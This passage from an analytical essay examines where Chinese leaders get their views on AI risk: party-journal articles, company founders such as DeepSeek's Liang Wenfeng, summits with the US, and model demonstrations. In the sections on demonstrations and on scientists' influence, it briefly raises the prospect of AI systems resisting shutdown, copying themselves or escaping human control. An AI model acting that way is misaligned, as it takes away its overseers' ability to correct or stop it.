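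How much the article matters depends on who wrote it, because pieces in *Qiushi* differ greatly in rank. A speech by Xi often comes first. Manoj Kewalramani, an analyst who follows the party press, described a 2026 issue that opened with Xi on the industries of the future and also carried an essay by Sun Maosong, a Tsinghua computer scientist, on how language models affect the production of knowledge. Appearing in the same issue as Xi's speech did not make Sun's essay party policy. Pieces by officials rank between Xi's speeches and essays like Sun's. Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government research institute for communications technology, published one in May. The journal also prints commentaries under pen names, which usually give the view of an office rather than one person. In July it ran "Let Technology Always Be a Tool for People" by "Wen Ping".

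Thibodeau attributes the November warning to the journal and gives no author. If it came from the editorial department, it would carry more weight than a professor's essay but less than a speech by Xi. Either way, the editors of a party journal deliberately printed a sentence about human survival, and somebody senior probably judged it compatible with what Xi had said in Shanghai. Its publication is good evidence that the idea has become acceptable, but weaker evidence that any top leader believes it.

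The article's timing suggests another explanation. Three days after it appeared, Xi met President Donald Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's own short account adds little detail. The article may have been meant to prepare party members for an agreement with the United States, or to show the Americans that China was serious. Either purpose would make it less useful as a guide to what the leaders privately think.

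### Other sources the leaders have

Several of the best-informed people Xi can ask about AI run companies. He has many more people to consult than Mao, who had few besides Qian Xuesen to ask about rockets. In January 2025 Premier Li Qiang invited Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, to a meeting of experts, and four weeks later Liang attended a meeting of business leaders with Xi. Liang had already told interviewers that DeepSeek's aim was AGI. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's success was the most obvious reason for the Politburo's study session on AI that April, which would mean that a company did more than any professor to put AI on the Politburo's agenda.

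Some Chinese AI scientists are also company founders. Tang Jie, for example, is a Tsinghua professor who co-founded Zhipu, also called Z.ai, one of China's leading AI companies. In June 2026 he predicted that China would match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for being good at finding security flaws, before the end of the year. Thibodeau reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea". Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence. A leader who consulted them might expect AI to become a powerful tool without worrying much about losing control of it.

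Founders have a stake in what the leaders conclude. Lily, another ChinaTalk contributor, says that everyone with enough technical knowledge to brief the government "has a horse in the AI race". The birth planning commission had a similar conflict of interest when it gave the leaders fertility figures.

Foreign governments are another source of the leadership's views on AI. At the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, China signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A year later Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi spoke in Shanghai about keeping AI under human control, his words were close to a principle his diplomats had already negotiated. He had also discussed AI guardrails with Trump that May.

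Leaders can also learn about AI from the systems themselves. Nobody could show Deng a China of four billion people in 2080, but Xi's aides can try out a model in an afternoon. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Demonstrations of what Mythos could do to computer networks had probably made the subject more urgent. Leaders can learn more about some dangers than others from such demonstrations. If a model breaks into a bank's computers, they can see that it is useful to criminals and spies. They depend more on scientists to judge whether a much more capable model would resist being shut down, because that question is still mostly a matter of argument.

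### The five tests so far

Scientists' advice on the importance of AI came before the 2017 plan, but so did the leaders' desire for a stronger technology industry. Xi's belief in AI's importance has lasted, and in May 2026 Yu Xiaohui was still repeating Xi's 2018 statement that developing AI was a strategic question for the country. Scientists helped give Xi a programme, but AlphaGo, DeepSeek and American competition would probably have convinced him that AI was important without the scientists.

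The belief that AI could escape human control is harder to trace. Gao, Yao and others had published warnings before Xi spoke of unprecedented risks in 2025, so their warnings could have influenced him. But Xi has not said what persuaded him, and no scientist has described changing Xi's mind. Zhao Ziyang, by contrast, told officials in 1983 that he had been reading Alvin Toffler.

Experts with different views have had at least some chance to be heard. Enthusiasts run companies and meet the premier, sceptics have published pieces comparing AI to a bubble, and Zeng Yi has used the party's main newspaper to call for caution. The debate is healthier than the one about grain yields in 1958, when nobody publicly corrected Qian. But it is still unclear whose reports reach Xi, and both Politburo lecturers came from the same group of colleagues.

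Even without Chinese scientists, Xi would very likely have said that people must control AI, because the party wants control of every powerful technology and foreign governments were pressing the same point. Scientists probably had more effect on specific concerns, such as the fear that an AI system might copy itself. Those concerns have reached a standards committee and perhaps the editors of *Qiushi*, but it is less certain that they have reached Xi.

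It is too soon to know whether his concern will last, since the sentence about human control is less than five months old. It will mean more if the government keeps to it even when it has reasons not to, for example by holding back a Chinese model that companies and ministries want to use. Moonshot's powerful Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 with no sign of close official scrutiny. Three ChinaTalk contributors gave 20, 35 and 45 per cent chances that the first Chinese equivalent of Mythos will come out with similarly little interference. Even if the government did hold that model back, it might do so to let the Ministry of State Security use it to break into foreign computers, rather than out of fear of the model.
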